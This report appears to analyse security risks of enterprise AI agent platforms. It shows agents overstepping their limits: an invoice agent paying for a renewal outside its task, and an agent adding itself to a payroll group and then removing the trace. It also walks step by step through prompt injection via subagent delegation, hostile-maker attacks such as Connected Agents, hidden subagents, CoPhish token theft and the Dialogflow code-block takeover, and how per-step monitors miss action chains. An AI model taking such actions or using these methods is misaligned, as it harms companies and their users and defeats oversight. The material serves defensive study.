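The objective counts in the first two columns of figures are for runs without the reviewer. On the three products that offer a reviewer, the baseline attacks reached no objectives when it was on, but delegation still reached all 13. A full score means that the attack reached each objective at least once in ten attempts, and on Claude Code it typically took about three attempts. Most failures happened because the main agent did not delegate, so the harness never relabelled the text to a different level. Once the harness had relabelled it, the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time on average.

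Escalation can also happen without delegation, when text from a file returns as a user message. Some harnesses make this possible by storing a goal and resending it to the model until the agent completes it. Others let an agent schedule a prompt for later. He et al. tested four such arrangements across Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and the attacks achieved every objective in all four. A scheduled task is harder to trace, because the harmful action may come long after the agent read the file.

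The attacker raised text to the system level in two stages. They first used delegation to install a custom subagent, and the harness then loaded that subagent's standing instructions whenever the subagent ran. When the instructions stated the harmful behaviour openly, the attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of objective and configuration, and in none on Claude Code. When they only told the subagent to call a separate script containing the harmful code, it succeeded in all 117. The models were much better at refusing harm stated in their instructions than at checking a script that the instructions gave them no reason to open.

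An instruction level affects whether the model attempts a call, and its effect depends entirely on the model's training. Whether the call succeeds depends on access rights, which software outside the model enforces. Even if a planted ticket reached the model as a system instruction, the ledger would still reject the call from a clerk using end-user credentials. In the coding tests, the agents already had the access they needed, and the relabelled text led them to use it.

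Codex can run in a sandbox without network access, with an automatic reviewer deciding which actions may go beyond it. If the harness applies a user label by mistake and the reviewer accepts that label as proof of consent, the reviewer grants a real permission because of a labeling error.

The evidence that the label itself causes the change is weaker than the scores make it appear. The baseline attacks used different wording from the delegation attacks, so the table does not isolate the label's effect. The Codex comparison used the same request, but the subagent also started a new conversation without the main agent's inspection of the code, and some of the effect may come from that lost context. This matters for defence because correcting the label would not restore what the main agent had learned.

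He and colleagues report no response from the vendors. They tested coding agents rather than the platforms where a company's staff build agents, but Copilot Studio's subagents and ChatGPT's scheduled runs are similar features. In the Now Assist attack, the record-management agent received its task from ServiceNow's own engine, not directly from the ticket. The same relabelling may have helped there, but AppOmni did not test for it.

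## What happens when an agent runs on its maker's credentials?

In the coding-agent tests, text from a file was labelled as a user's request when it reached the model. Similarly, when an agent runs on its maker's credentials, a clerk's request reaches the target system as if the maker had sent it. This can happen without an attacker, even when the maker is honest and the clerk has a good reason to ask.

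### One request, from sign-in to log

Suppose the finance administrator builds the supplier agent in Copilot Studio, following the steps that Microsoft gives for connectors. A clerk's question then reaches the ledger like this:

1. **Sign-in.** The administrator adds the ledger tool and signs in to the ledger to create a connection. In the tool's "Credentials to use" setting, the administrator selects "Maker-provided credentials".
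2. **Publication.** A security scan warns about that choice, as Microsoft describes, and the administrator publishes anyway.
3. **Sharing.** The administrator shares the agent with the support team. Nobody's permissions in the ledger change.
4. **Question.** A clerk signs in to Teams and asks the agent what the company paid a supplier last month.
5. **Call.** The model picks the ledger tool, and the platform calls the ledger over the administrator's connection.
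6. **Check.** The ledger checks the administrator's rights, returns the payment and logs a read by the administrator.
7. **Answer.** The agent gives the clerk the figure.

The clerk did sign in, but only to the agent. Access to the ledger relies on a separate sign-in, which the administrator completed before the clerk saw the agent. A company can therefore require users to sign in to every agent and still have no control over who reaches the ledger. Microsoft wrote in a security post of 12 February 2026 that "every user of the agent inherits the maker's permissions".

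Those permissions can also grow. A connection usually stores a sign-in rather than a list of rights, so the ledger applies whatever rights the administrator has at the time of the call. If the company later lets the administrator see a second subsidiary's accounts, the support team may gain access to them the same day, without any change to the agent.

### Two accounts, one person

Separation of duties is a rule that splits a sensitive task between people so that nobody can complete it alone. Suppose a clerk must file a ticket to change a vendor's bank details, and a finance administrator must check the request before editing the vendor's record. To save time, the administrator gives the agent a tool for editing vendor details and leaves the tool set to use maker credentials.

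A clerk can now file the ticket and ask the agent to make the change. The ticket system records the clerk, and the vendor file records the administrator. An auditor who compares the two finds the two names the rule requires, even though only one person took part. The rule assumes that each account's actions reflect its owner's decisions, which is no longer true of the administrator's account.

The record can also wrongly implicate the maker. If the new bank details belong to a fraudster, the change appears in the vendor file under the name of an administrator who may have been away when the agent made it. An administrator who made the change by hand could blame the agent.

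| Setting | Account in the ledger's log | What the entry establishes |
|---|---|---|
| End-user credentials | The clerk | Whose account made the request |
| Maker credentials | The administrator | Neither who asked nor whether an agent was involved |
| Agent identity | The agent's account | That the agent made the call, but not who asked |

The agent platform and the application it accesses keep separate logs. Obsidian Security gives the example of a sales representative with no Salesforce licence who gets confidential pricing through an administrator's Copilot agent. Copilot's log records that the representative started an agent, and Salesforce's log records a valid administrator session, but neither log links the two events. Obsidian has a commercial interest here because it sells a product that links them, but its explanation follows from how the agent connects, since Salesforce receives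 only the administrator's credential.

An investigator with both logs could try to match their entries by time. That might work for a single call when there is little other activity, but it becomes guesswork when several people are using the agent at once or the administrator is also working in Salesforce. The investigator must also suspect an agent in the first place, and nothing in the Salesforce entry suggests that one was involved.

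The platform's log may also have gaps. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in August and September 2025, Copilot Studio did not log four kinds of change that Microsoft's documentation said it did: changes to an agent's sharing, authentication and conversation logging, and the publication of new versions. Microsoft fixed all four, but by November Datadog could no longer reliably produce the events for authentication and conversation logging. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it could not reproduce the problem. Without these records, an investigator may be unable to tell who could use an agent on a given day.

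Activity is hardest to trace when the agent does not require sign-in. Pluto Security found that visitors to an agent's unauthenticated demo website could use every tool except the one that operates a computer. Datadog notes that Copilot logs an interaction only if the user has signed in. If such an agent has a tool that runs on its maker's credentials, the target system records the maker, and the interaction log has no entry for the visitor. The first step in Microsoft's instructions for maker credentials is to use an authenticated channel.

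### Why makers choose it

The simplest reason to run an agent on its maker's credentials is that the agent then works. In November 2025, the blog It Ain't Boring described a maker's attempts to get a tool running on end-user credentials. The connection manager showed a working connection, but the agent kept asking the maker to verify it. Adding another connection did not help. Switching to maker credentials fixed the problem immediately, though the blogger did not fully understand why.

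Other makers want to serve colleagues who have no account in the target system. In *How can I publish a CoPilot from Studio*, Duffy (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum how to let a team query ServiceNow through an agent. The team had no ServiceNow connections, and Duffy considered the maker's read-only access sufficient. The suggestion in the official reply did not work, and a co-worker eventually pointed out the "Credentials to use" setting.

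Duffy wanted people with no access to ServiceNow to read data from it, which a security reviewer would call privilege escalation. This may have been entirely reasonable, but the problem is that the setting let Duffy decide alone, without involving whoever is responsible for ServiceNow. They might have agreed, or might have pointed to records that the team should not see.

On some channels, makers have little choice but to use their own credentials. According to Microsoft, tools cannot ask users to sign in on the demo website, in a mobile app or through channels that run on Azure Bot Service. Unattended agents have the same problem. Microsoft says that if a tool lacks a sign-in during an unattended run, the agent sends a message asking for credentials, and the session cannot continue without a reply. An administrator who blocks maker credentials therefore stops these agents too.

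An agent that both runs automatically and answers users' questions can give those users its maker's access. Suppose the administrator has the supplier agent reconcile invoices every night as well as answer the support team's questions. The nightly run needs the ledger tool on maker credentials. That setting applies whenever the agent uses the tool, so the clerks who chat with the agent during the day get the administrator's access too. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* says makers see a warning about this before they publish. Separate agents for the two jobs would avoid the problem, provided the clerks cannot use the nightly one.

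Microsoft has been slow to provide an alternative. It promised general release of triggers that run on end-user credentials on 2 June 2025, according to a company notice reposted in cloudscout.one's *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation*. According to documentation from May 2026, triggers could still use only the maker's credentials. The feature appeared again in the plans covered by Dynamics Communities' *Power Platform 2026 Release Wave 1*, before Microsoft announced the July 2026 preview.

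### Which setting is the default?

Microsoft's February 2026 post appears to contradict itself about which credentials tools use by default. It says makers may leave author authentication (an older name for maker credentials) on because it is the default for "certain tools", but also says that tool authentication in Copilot Studio defaults to end-user credentials.

The documentation for individual tools largely resolves this. Microsoft listed end-user credentials as the default for connectors and automated flows in May 2026, and had already done so for connectors in February 2025. The exception is computer use, a tool in preview that operates a Windows machine with a virtual mouse and keyboard. In April 2026 Microsoft listed maker credentials as the tool's default and warned that anyone using a shared agent can act with the maker's access on that machine. Pluto Security lists the same default.

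| Date of statement | Source | What it covers | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Microsoft | Connectors | End-user credentials |
| 12 February 2026 | Microsoft | Tools in general | End-user credentials, but maker credentials for "certain tools" |
| April 2026 | Microsoft | Computer use | Maker credentials |
| May 2026 | Microsoft | Connectors and flows | End-user credentials |
| May 2026 | Microsoft | Event triggers | Maker credentials only |
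| May–June 2026 | Obsidian Security | Connectors | Maker credentials |
| Undated | BeyondTrust | Tools | "Often" maker credentials |

Obsidian's statement is therefore wrong about connectors if the product matches its documentation, but some evidence suggests that it did not always match. Duffy wrote on 5 January 2026 that Copilot Studio had recently stopped warning that publishing would use the maker's credentials and had started asking colleagues for their own. That suggests a change around December 2025, long after the documentation first gave end-user credentials as the default. This is only one maker's recollection, and the old warning may have concerned another setting. But such a change would explain why BeyondTrust's researchers often found maker credentials preselected.

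Most likely, connectors and flows now default to end-user credentials, and computer use defaults to the maker's. This is consistent with BeyondTrust's "often" but not with Obsidian's general rule. An existing agent may be set up differently, especially if it was built before a default changed.

The default also matters less than the people arguing over it suggest. A safe default protects against makers who never open the setting, but makers can still change it. Duffy and the blogger at It Ain't Boring both had tools on end-user credentials, and when the sign-in got in their way, both looked for a workaround and switched to maker credentials.

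### When the maker leaves

Obsidian describes an IT administrator who builds an agent to answer HR questions, runs it on maker credentials, and leaves the company six months later. The company disables the administrator's Active Directory account, but the agent keeps answering questions. Obsidian says this is because the connector's credentials persist regardless of what happens to the account.

This generally conflicts with how Microsoft's sign-in system works. Microsoft says an Entra ID access token lasts one hour by default. To get another, the application presents a longer-lived credential called a refresh token, and Entra ID checks whether the user is still authorised. Once administrators have disabled the account in Entra ID and revoked its refresh tokens, the account can get no new tokens for any application tied to Entra ID. A company that also runs its own Active Directory needs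 to act there too. After that, a tool that reads SharePoint as the departed maker should normally stop working within about an hour.

Pieter Veenstra of the blog SharePains tested this in December 2020 on Power Automate, Microsoft's product for automated workflows, or flows. Veenstra created three flows under a test account and then disabled the account. The scheduled flow and the one that responded to events broke because they ran as their owner. The third, which a colleague started by hand, kept working because it used the colleague's connections.

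Microsoft's guidance is consistent with the test. *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* warns that flows can fail if their connections belong to the departed user's account, and a separate Microsoft blog post recommends non-human accounts partly to prevent such failures. Copilot Studio agents use the same family of connectors, so their tools probably fail in the same way, but a six-year-old test of flows does not prove that.

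Obsidian's scenario can still happen with systems that do not depend on Entra ID for each new session. Entra ID cannot directly revoke a session token that another application has issued. An API key, a fixed secret that software presents instead of signing in as a person, does not expire when someone's directory account is closed. Microsoft says the computer-use tool can also store user names and passwords for websites and desktop programs. If the HR system has its own login and nobody closes the administrator's account there, the agent may keep using that account indefinitely. The outcome depends on how the agent signs in, which Obsidian does not specify.

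The agent stays published in either case. Microsoft warned in a February post that orphaned agents, whose owners have left or have disabled accounts, might continue to run and access data. A single agent may have a SharePoint tool that fails and an HR tool that still works, with nobody responsible for noticing either.

A maker who changes jobs within the company may create a longer-lasting problem than one who leaves, because the account stays active, nothing breaks, and nobody has a reason to look at the agent. Nobody has a reason to look at an agent that people have stopped using, either. Microsoft warns that users can still call such an agent, and that a forgotten tool running on maker credentials might then carry out a privileged operation. Microsoft gives security teams searches for published agents idle for 30 days and for unused connections on maker credentials.

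### Agent-owned accounts in ChatGPT

In ChatGPT workspace agents, the builder makes the same choice for each app connection. If the builder connects a personal account as the "agent-owned" one, the request reaches the target system under the builder's identity, as in Copilot Studio.

OpenAI requires shared authentication for every app that an agent uses in Slack, because Slack cannot pause a run for each person to sign in. A builder whose agent uses personal connections in ChatGPT has to switch them to shared connections before adding the agent to a Slack channel. The quickest way is to share the account the builder is already using.

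Who can use that account then depends on who is in the Slack channel. The builder can set the agent to respond only when mentioned or to respond to every message in the channel. With the second setting, a colleague could trigger a call on the builder's account without meaning to use an agent. OpenAI advises builders who share a personal account to choose a trusted channel with only company employees and to limit what the connection can do.

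OpenAI treats publishing an agent with such a connection as a separate permission, which administrators can grant to selected roles. Like Microsoft, it warns them directly that anyone who can use the agent may be able to read data or take actions "as the creator". By default, actions that change data need approval during the run, but reading data does not. Approval helps prevent mistakes, but it is no safeguard if the clerk who wants the change also approves it.

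For customers on the enterprise and education plans, OpenAI lists exportable logs of each connector call and its sign-in, along with traces of every run and a history of changes to every agent. These should make it easier to work out which run produced a call. But the target system still logs the call under the shared account, so someone who starts from the ledger's records has to know that the account belongs to an agent before they can look for the run.

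### Shared connections before AI agents

Makers were already sharing their access before language models could use it. Copilot Studio grew out of Power Virtual Agents, a product for building chatbots with fixed conversation paths. BeyondTrust notes that Copilot Studio's connectors come from the Power Platform, Microsoft's set of tools for building applications and automating work with little or no programming. The distinction between user and maker credentials already existed in 2020. In Veenstra's test, before the account was disabled, the flow that a colleague started by hand sent mail as the colleague, while the other two flows ran as their owner.

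Veenstra recommended moving important flows to centrally managed service accounts. One reader of SharePains objected that a single account with access to everything would amount to "God-mode", and suggested a separate account for each team or large project. The same reader called connection reuse one of the biggest security flaws in Power Automate, and proposed that the product compare the person running a flow with the person who authenticated its connection. Obsidian now sells a similar check for agents, which compares the user's rights with those of the account the agent is about to use.

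Microsoft's *Configuring end user authentication* shows that by July 2024 Copilot Studio offered the choice under the names "Copilot author authentication" and "User authentication". Its advice on when to use each was much like Microsoft's current guidance. Security researchers were meanwhile focusing on how makers used such options. Silberman's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Vulnerabilities* summarises a video in which Michael Bargury and colleagues at the security firm Zenity presented six weaknesses in Copilot Studio, including weak authentication that led makers to share agents too widely.

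Unlike an agent's users, people who could only run a shared flow were confined to its fixed steps. The SharePains reader was more worried about people who could do more than run a flow, and warned that sharing a flow with someone could let that person reuse the owner's connection to send mail or read data. Microsoft's Power Platform also lets a maker share the connection itself, with a "Can use + share" permission that allows the recipient to share it with others.

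## What can someone with builder's rights do on purpose?

Sharing the right to edit an agent can give away more than sharing a connection. A shared connection lets a colleague use one account, but an editor decides what the agent does with its maker's access and with the access of everyone who uses the agent. The editor may be a hostile colleague or an outsider who has taken over a colleague's account, and the platform treats both the same way.

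### What an editor can do anyway

According to Microsoft's *Share agents with other users*, a co-author of a Copilot Studio agent can view, edit, configure, share and publish it, but not delete it. A co-author can also remove anyone else's access except the owner's, and can run the agent's automated flows from a test panel even if nobody has shared those flows with them. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Microsoft Copilot Studio* (2026) lists the same five rights for the Editor role that Microsoft launched in October 2026.

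Many people can hold builder's rights. Pluto Security's *Securing Copilot Studio* notes that by default anyone with a licence for Power Apps, Microsoft's app-building product, can create an agent, and that agents are published without formal review. Microsoft 365 Copilot agents used to have a single owner, but a Microsoft notice in itelio's *M365 Copilot Agent now support multiple users* scheduled multiple-owner support for August 2026.

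Suppose the finance administrator makes a colleague co-author of the supplier agent, and the colleague turns hostile.

| Builder's right | How the colleague could use it |
|---|---|
| Change the instructions | Have the agent mail a copy of every ledger answer to an outside address |
| Add a tool | Add a payroll tool on end-user credentials, then wait for someone with payroll access to use the agent |
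| Link agents | Call the ledger tool from a second agent that the colleague controls |
| Publish | Release the altered version, under the company's name, to everyone who already trusts the agent |
| Run code, on platforms that allow it | Read whatever the machine running the code can reach |

None of this requires a flaw in the platform. A hostile insider with edit rights is already dangerous, so a clever technique may change little. That is a fair objection to research on malicious makers, though it applies to some findings much more than to others.

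### Borrowing another agent's tools

Microsoft announced Connected Agents at its Build conference in 2025. The feature lets one Copilot Studio agent call another, so a maker who has set up an email tool for one agent does not have to rebuild it for the next.

Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents* demonstrates how a hostile maker could use it:

1. An honest maker builds a customer support agent that sends email from the company's support address. The email tool runs on the maker's credentials, because customers should hear from that address and not from whoever is using the agent.
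2. The maker publishes the agent and leaves connections from other agents on, which is the default.
3. The attacker, perhaps an employee about to leave, builds a second agent and links it to the first.
4. The second agent has the first send whatever the attacker wants, and the messages leave from the real support address.

If the attacker also published the second agent without a sign-in requirement, Zenity warns, anyone on the internet could send mail as the company.

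It is unclear how much access the attacker needs beforehand. Zenity says the default setting exposes an agent to every other agent in the same environment, which is the Power Platform's container for a group of agents and their data. According to Microsoft's *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent*, the maker creating the link must also own the other agent or have it shared with them. An employee who only works in the same environment should therefore fail at the third step. But Microsoft does not specify whether permission to chat with an agent counts as having it shared. If it does, every maker in the environment can link to any agent there that the company has shared with all its staff.

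Linking another agent to the support agent mainly makes misuse harder to notice. Anyone who can chat with the support agent can already ask it to send an email, and anyone who can edit it can do more harm. An attacker who links to it changes none of its settings, so its owner won't discover the link by checking them. Zenity found that Copilot Studio does not show owners which agents have connected to theirs. The support agent's activity tab also stays empty, and the call is recorded only under the attacker's agent. Zenity has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells a product that shows both sides of the connection, but anyone with two test agents could check it.

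The impersonation depends on the tool using maker credentials. With end-user credentials, the tool would send email from the mailbox of whoever was using the attacker's agent, so it could not send from the support address.

*Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors* (Underhill, 2025) brought the finding to a wider audience on 30 December 2025. Neither Underhill nor Zenity reports a reply from Microsoft. Microsoft's documentation presents the open default as intended and explains how an owner can turn it off.

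### A subagent that colleagues may be unable to read

When an editor rewrites an agent's instructions, the next colleague who opens the agent can read the new text. Pluto Security describes a less visible way to change what an agent tells people.

When several makers share an agent, one of them can add a subagent and write its instructions and a description of the questions it handles. The parent agent's model uses the description to decide where to send each question. In one of Pluto's tests, the model sent a question about remote work to a subagent because the description covered HR policies. The subagent's instructions then appear word for word as the reply. Under the default setting, the parent agent adds nothing, and the chat does not show that a subagent wrote the answer.

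A hostile co-maker could write a subagent description that matches questions about changing bank details and have the subagent reply with a link to a fake payroll page. Copilot Studio would make the link clickable.

The subagent can be concealed because of how Copilot Studio stores it. Pluto found that it is a record inside the parent agent, with no account of its own. Makers' default role, Environment Maker, lets them read only the records they created. Administrators and holders of the System Customizer or Support User role can read everyone's. Pluto concludes that a maker with only the default role cannot read what a colleague's subagent will tell users, even if that maker owns the parent agent. Microsoft sends no alert when someone adds a subagent.

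That conclusion may be too strong. Pluto derives it from each role's permissions, but Microsoft says people who share an agent can all edit its topics, and Pluto found topics stored in the same table as subagents. Sharing an agent must therefore give co-makers some access beyond what their role provides. The conclusion holds only if that extra access does not cover a newly added subagent. A company could settle this in its own environment with two ordinary maker accounts.

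Pluto has submitted three findings to Microsoft's security team and is withholding the details until disclosure is complete. It does not say whether the hidden subagent is one of them, and it reports no response from Microsoft.

These subagents, which Pluto calls "connected", exist only as part of their parent, whereas Zenity's demonstration linked two separately published agents.

### A login button on a Microsoft address

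The objection about insiders is weakest against CoPhish, because one version of the attack needs no access to the victim's company. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) describes how an attacker with only a trial licence can build an agent in their own Microsoft tenant, the separate area of Microsoft's cloud that each customer gets.

The attack uses an ordinary consent screen, on which a person allows an application to act for them. Criminals have long sent people to such screens on behalf of malicious applications. Copilot Studio contributes a convincing place to start and a way to collect the result:

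1. The attacker registers an application that asks for access to, say, a person's email, and sets it as the agent's sign-in service.
2. Copilot Studio lets makers edit the steps an agent follows at sign-in. The attacker adds one that forwards the user's token to an outside server.
3. The attacker publishes the agent to its demo website, which is on a genuine Microsoft address and resembles Microsoft's own Copilot pages, and sends the target a link.
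4. The target clicks "Login", accepts the permissions and copies a confirmation code into the chat, as Copilot Studio normally requires.
5. The agent receives the token and forwards it. The target can then chat with the agent as usual.

The target's own web traffic shows no connection to the attacker, because Microsoft's servers send the token.

Whether this attack works on someone depends on what access they can approve. An Application Administrator, who manages a company's applications, can approve almost any access for an application from outside the company, so an attacker can target one without having any access to the company. An ordinary employee can approve much less, so to target one, the attacker in Datadog's scenario first needs an account in the same company to register the application there. By default, any member can register an application.

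Microsoft had already changed its default policy in July 2025 to stop ordinary employees from approving access to SharePoint and OneDrive files. They could still approve access to email, chats, calendars and OneNote notebooks. Microsoft announced a further change for late October 2025, after which they could approve access only to OneNote of these. Neither change applies to Application Administrators. TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked* reports that Microsoft called CoPhish a social engineering technique and said it would work on addressing it.

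The label is accurate, since the attack fails if the target declines. But checking a link's address before signing in, as people learn to do, doesn't expose the attack because the address is genuine.

CoPhish also reverses the flow of access seen with maker credentials, because the maker gets the user's access. The same can happen inside a company without a fake application, because the maker controls the agent's instructions and tools. End-user credentials limit the agent to T ∩ U, which protects the maker's data by stopping a clerk from exceeding U. They don't protect users from a hostile maker, who chooses T and decides what the agent does with it when an administrator logs in.

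### One edit permission and every agent's conversations

In the Microsoft cases, the attacker misuses an agent they built, were allowed to edit or could link to. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (7 July 2026) describes a flaw in Google's Dialogflow CX that let someone with edit rights over one agent take control of others.

Dialogflow CX is a Google Cloud product for building chatbots, which companies use for tasks such as customer support and banking. Its agents follow playbooks, which can contain Code Blocks, short Python programs that Google runs on its own servers during a conversation. Within a project (a customer's container for related cloud resources), all agents that used Code Blocks shared one running environment, which the customer could not see or control.

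The attacker needed a single permission, to update playbooks, and a company could restrict that permission to one agent. The attack then took four steps:

1. The attacker added a Code Block to that agent. Varonis found no restrictions on what its code could do.
2. The code replaced a system file that Google used to run every Code Block in the environment. The file should have been read-only but was not.
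3. From then on, the attacker's version ran whenever any agent in the project executed a Code Block. It could read the full conversation, send it to an outside server and make the chatbot post messages, such as a request to re-enter a password.
4. The attacker restored the original Code Block. The console looked normal again, but the altered file kept running.

Google's logs did not record the replaced file, but they did record the playbook update, so a customer who knew to look could find the first step. The environment was outside the security perimeter that Google sells to stop data leaving a project, and it had open internet access. An attacker could therefore send conversations out even if the customer had bought that protection.

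The Hacker News (2026) reports that the flaw affected only agents with Code Blocks, although Varonis writes that an attacker could control every agent in the project. According to The Hacker News, the realistic attacker is a malicious insider or someone using a compromised developer account. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June. Neither company knows of any real attack.

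This lets an insider do much more than they otherwise could. As The Hacker News points out, what looked like permission to edit content was in effect permission to run code. A company that let a contractor edit only its store-hours chatbot had made a sensible decision about a low-risk agent, but the permission also gave the contractor access to its banking chatbot's conversations.

### Why a shared service identity widens an edit right

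Rogue Agent spread through a shared environment. Other findings on Google's platforms involve a shared account, which similarly extends what someone with edit rights can do.

Suppose a company has three agents, and each needs some set of rights: A₁ to read the FAQ, A₂ to read the ledger and A₃ to read payroll. If each agent has its own account, someone who takes over the FAQ agent gets A₁. If all three run on one account, that account must hold everything that any of them needs:

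S = A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ A₃.

The symbol ∪ means everything in any of the sets. The FAQ agent's short tool list does not limit an editor, who can change the tools or, as in the AgentCore attacks, run code that reads the account's credentials. Permission to edit even the least important agent therefore gives the editor the account's full rights, including rights the company granted for agents the editor has never seen.

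Google Cloud automatically creates accounts called service agents, which let Google products reach a customer's resources. Unit 42's *Double Agents* explains that Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI systems, gave deployed agents one of these accounts by default. The account belonged to the project and the product, not to the individual agent, and it could read every storage bucket in the project.

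In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) started with permission to update one agent and hid their own code inside a currency-conversion tool. When someone used the tool, the code ran on the agent's machine and collected the service agent's token. With that token they could read all the project's chat sessions, its agents' stored memories and the contents of the project's storage buckets, none of which the update permission allowed them to read.

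An editor can sometimes gain wider access without running code. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse* (2025) describes Dialogflow tools that ran under a broadly privileged service agent. Someone with permission to edit tools could point one at a different Google address, set it to sign in as the service agent, and then start programs elsewhere in the company's cloud that they had no permission to run. An earlier flaw, recorded in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), similarly let people who could edit one Dialogflow agent's webhooks (its calls to outside services) gain access to the whole project.

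The shared identity mattered little in Rogue Agent. Varonis retrieved a token for a Google service account from the environment, but the account had few rights. The danger would have grown if Google had later given the account more rights.

Copilot Studio is better protected on this point. Pluto tried more than 20 techniques to make an agent's web requests reach internal addresses, including those where cloud machines keep their credentials, and Copilot Studio blocked them all. Each new agent there also has its own Entra identity, although a co-maker's subagent shares its parent's.

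### Bugs, design choices and insiders

| Finding | What the attacker needs first | Insider or stolen account? | Bug or design choice | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected Agents | A maker's account in the same environment and, according to Microsoft, a share of the target agent | Yes | Design choice | Microsoft documents the default and how to turn it off |
| Hidden subagent | Edit rights on a shared agent | Yes | Design choice, if Pluto is right about who can read it | None reported |
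| CoPhish against an employee | An account in the employee's company, and the employee's consent | Yes | Deception using intended features | Microsoft narrowed what employees can approve |
| CoPhish against an Application Administrator | The administrator's consent | No | Deception using intended features | Microsoft said it would address the technique |
| Rogue Agent | Permission to update playbooks for one agent | Yes | Bug | Google fixed it by June 2026 |
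| Shared service agent in Vertex AI | Permission to update one agent | Yes | Design choice, according to Google | Google called it "working as intended" |

Google responded differently to reports about two of its products. It treated an editor's use of the service agent in Dialogflow as a flaw, and by October 2025 it had fixed the issue Tenable found. For Vertex AI, Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the service worked as intended, though it passed their report to the product team.

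Google's position on Vertex AI has some logic, because developers there upload code as a normal part of building an agent, so permission to update an agent has to include permission to run code. Customers can also replace the shared account. After Unit 42 reported its findings, Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses these accounts, and recommended giving an agent a dedicated account with only the rights it needs. But if a company keeps the default, anyone who can update one agent can access data from all of them, and Google has not promised a patch to change this.

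## How can permitted actions add up to a result nobody permitted?

On Google's Vertex AI, someone who can edit one agent can reach data that their own permissions do not cover. Action chaining, by contrast, doesn't require any gain in access. When the finance administrator uses the supplier agent, the agent can read the ledger and email it to a stranger, even with end-user credentials.

### Checking a step and checking a sequence

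An agent's run is a sequence of actions. Before each action, a check allows or refuses it based on the action and the current state of the system. The company also has rules about the run as a whole, such as "ledger data stays inside the company". Action chaining occurs when the check allows every action but the sequence breaks one of these rules. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls this a compositional authorization failure. It can happen even when the check works correctly, because the check evaluates only one action at a time.

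*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes local violations from cumulative ones. A local violation is evident from the proposed call and its values, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. Detecting a cumulative violation requires relating the call to earlier events.

Whether a check stops a chain of actions therefore depends on what information the check has and whether the company has a rule against the chain. Many such rules are unwritten because a company could rely on its employees to understand them.

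### Five kinds of chain

Mailing out the ledger is a data-flow chain, in which one action brings data into the run and a later one sends it somewhere it should not go. A check on recipients would catch a stranger's address, but it would miss a case that Hossain and colleagues describe. A user wants an agent to reconcile supplier invoices but send the company's outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, then ask to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, the agent may send files, and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent has already filled the file with data the user wanted withheld.

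In an authority chain, one action changes the rights that the next one uses. Suppose an onboarding agent has its own account, which can add any account to a project group and open any folder available to its groups. The agent adds itself to the payroll group and then reads the payroll folder. The system checks the second action against the agent's rights after the first, so it correctly determines that the agent has access. If the agent then removes itself from the group, an administrator who compares the group's membership before and after the run will find no difference.

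Through accumulation, an agent can reach a result nobody permitted by repeating a single permitted action. Suppose a support agent may issue refunds of up to 500 euros each. Forty refunds of 490 euros pay out 19,600 euros, and each one passes a check that would refuse a single refund of 501 euros. The limit on each refund caps the total only if the number of refunds is also limited. OpenAI suggests assessing an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required, which in this case is far more than a 500-euro refund.

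Forty refunds may be proper if forty customers received faulty goods but fraudulent if they all went to one person, and the amounts alone don't distinguish the two cases. If each refund happens in a separate conversation, even a complete record of one conversation shows only an ordinary refund. Disclosures can add up in the same way. Pandey and colleagues consider an agent whose user has consented to share a limited amount of calendar information. Each step the agent takes stays within that consent, but the steps together exceed it.

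In an inference chain, individually harmless records together reveal a confidential fact. The supplier agent has no payroll tool, but it can read tickets and the ledger. Suppose the ledger shows that a department's wages came to 41,200 euros in March and 45,700 in April, and a ticket requests a laptop for the department's only new starter in April. If nobody else's pay changed and the new starter worked the full month, they earn 4,500 euros a month. Someone with access to tickets and the ledger, but not payroll, can therefore learn a colleague's salary.

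An agent can also reveal a fact through its choices. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free or busy, but not why. In one run, the busy period is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same period is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both runs, so neither offer is wrong by itself. But the choice depends on the reason the user is busy, so someone who knows the pattern could infer the interview from the slot offered.

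The rule that the assistant breaks compares two runs, t and t′. In simplified notation, let low(t) be the request and its declared purpose, D(t) the private information that the purpose allows the agent to use, and out(t) what it discloses. The rule is:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(t) = D(t′), then out(t) = out(t′).

Any single run satisfies this rule, because only a difference between runs can break it. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never flags a compliant run cannot detect any of these violations, whatever model or method it uses. To detect them, a monitor must compare runs or accept false alarms, for example by blocking every proposal once the assistant has read why a slot is busy.

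This result shows what a monitor cannot detect, but it does not show that assistants leak information this way. A difference between two runs may also have an innocent cause, such as an arbitrary choice between free slots. Most of the other rules that Pandey and colleagues consider concern a single run, so a monitor with a good enough record of that run can enforce them. In the invoice example, the record would need to show where the file's contents came from.

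The last kind of chain creates a commitment, as when OpenAI's invoice agent tries to renew a lapsing document-signing subscription, a payment within its limits but outside its task. OpenAI compares how three kinds of worker would handle this:

| Who processes the invoices | Response to the lapsing subscription |
|---|---|
| An employee | Recognises a new commitment and refers it to someone else |
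| Conventional software | Stops, because renewal is outside its rules |
| An agent | May infer that renewal supports its task and try to pay |

This case is the least chain-like of the five because a single payment does the harm, but its effect depends on the steps before it. A payment to the same vendor for the same amount could settle an approved invoice or commit the company to another contract. The approved-vendor list, the payment limit and the payment tool each permit their part of the transaction, but none of them covers the decision to sign the contract.

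### Can a company work out in advance what its permissions allow?

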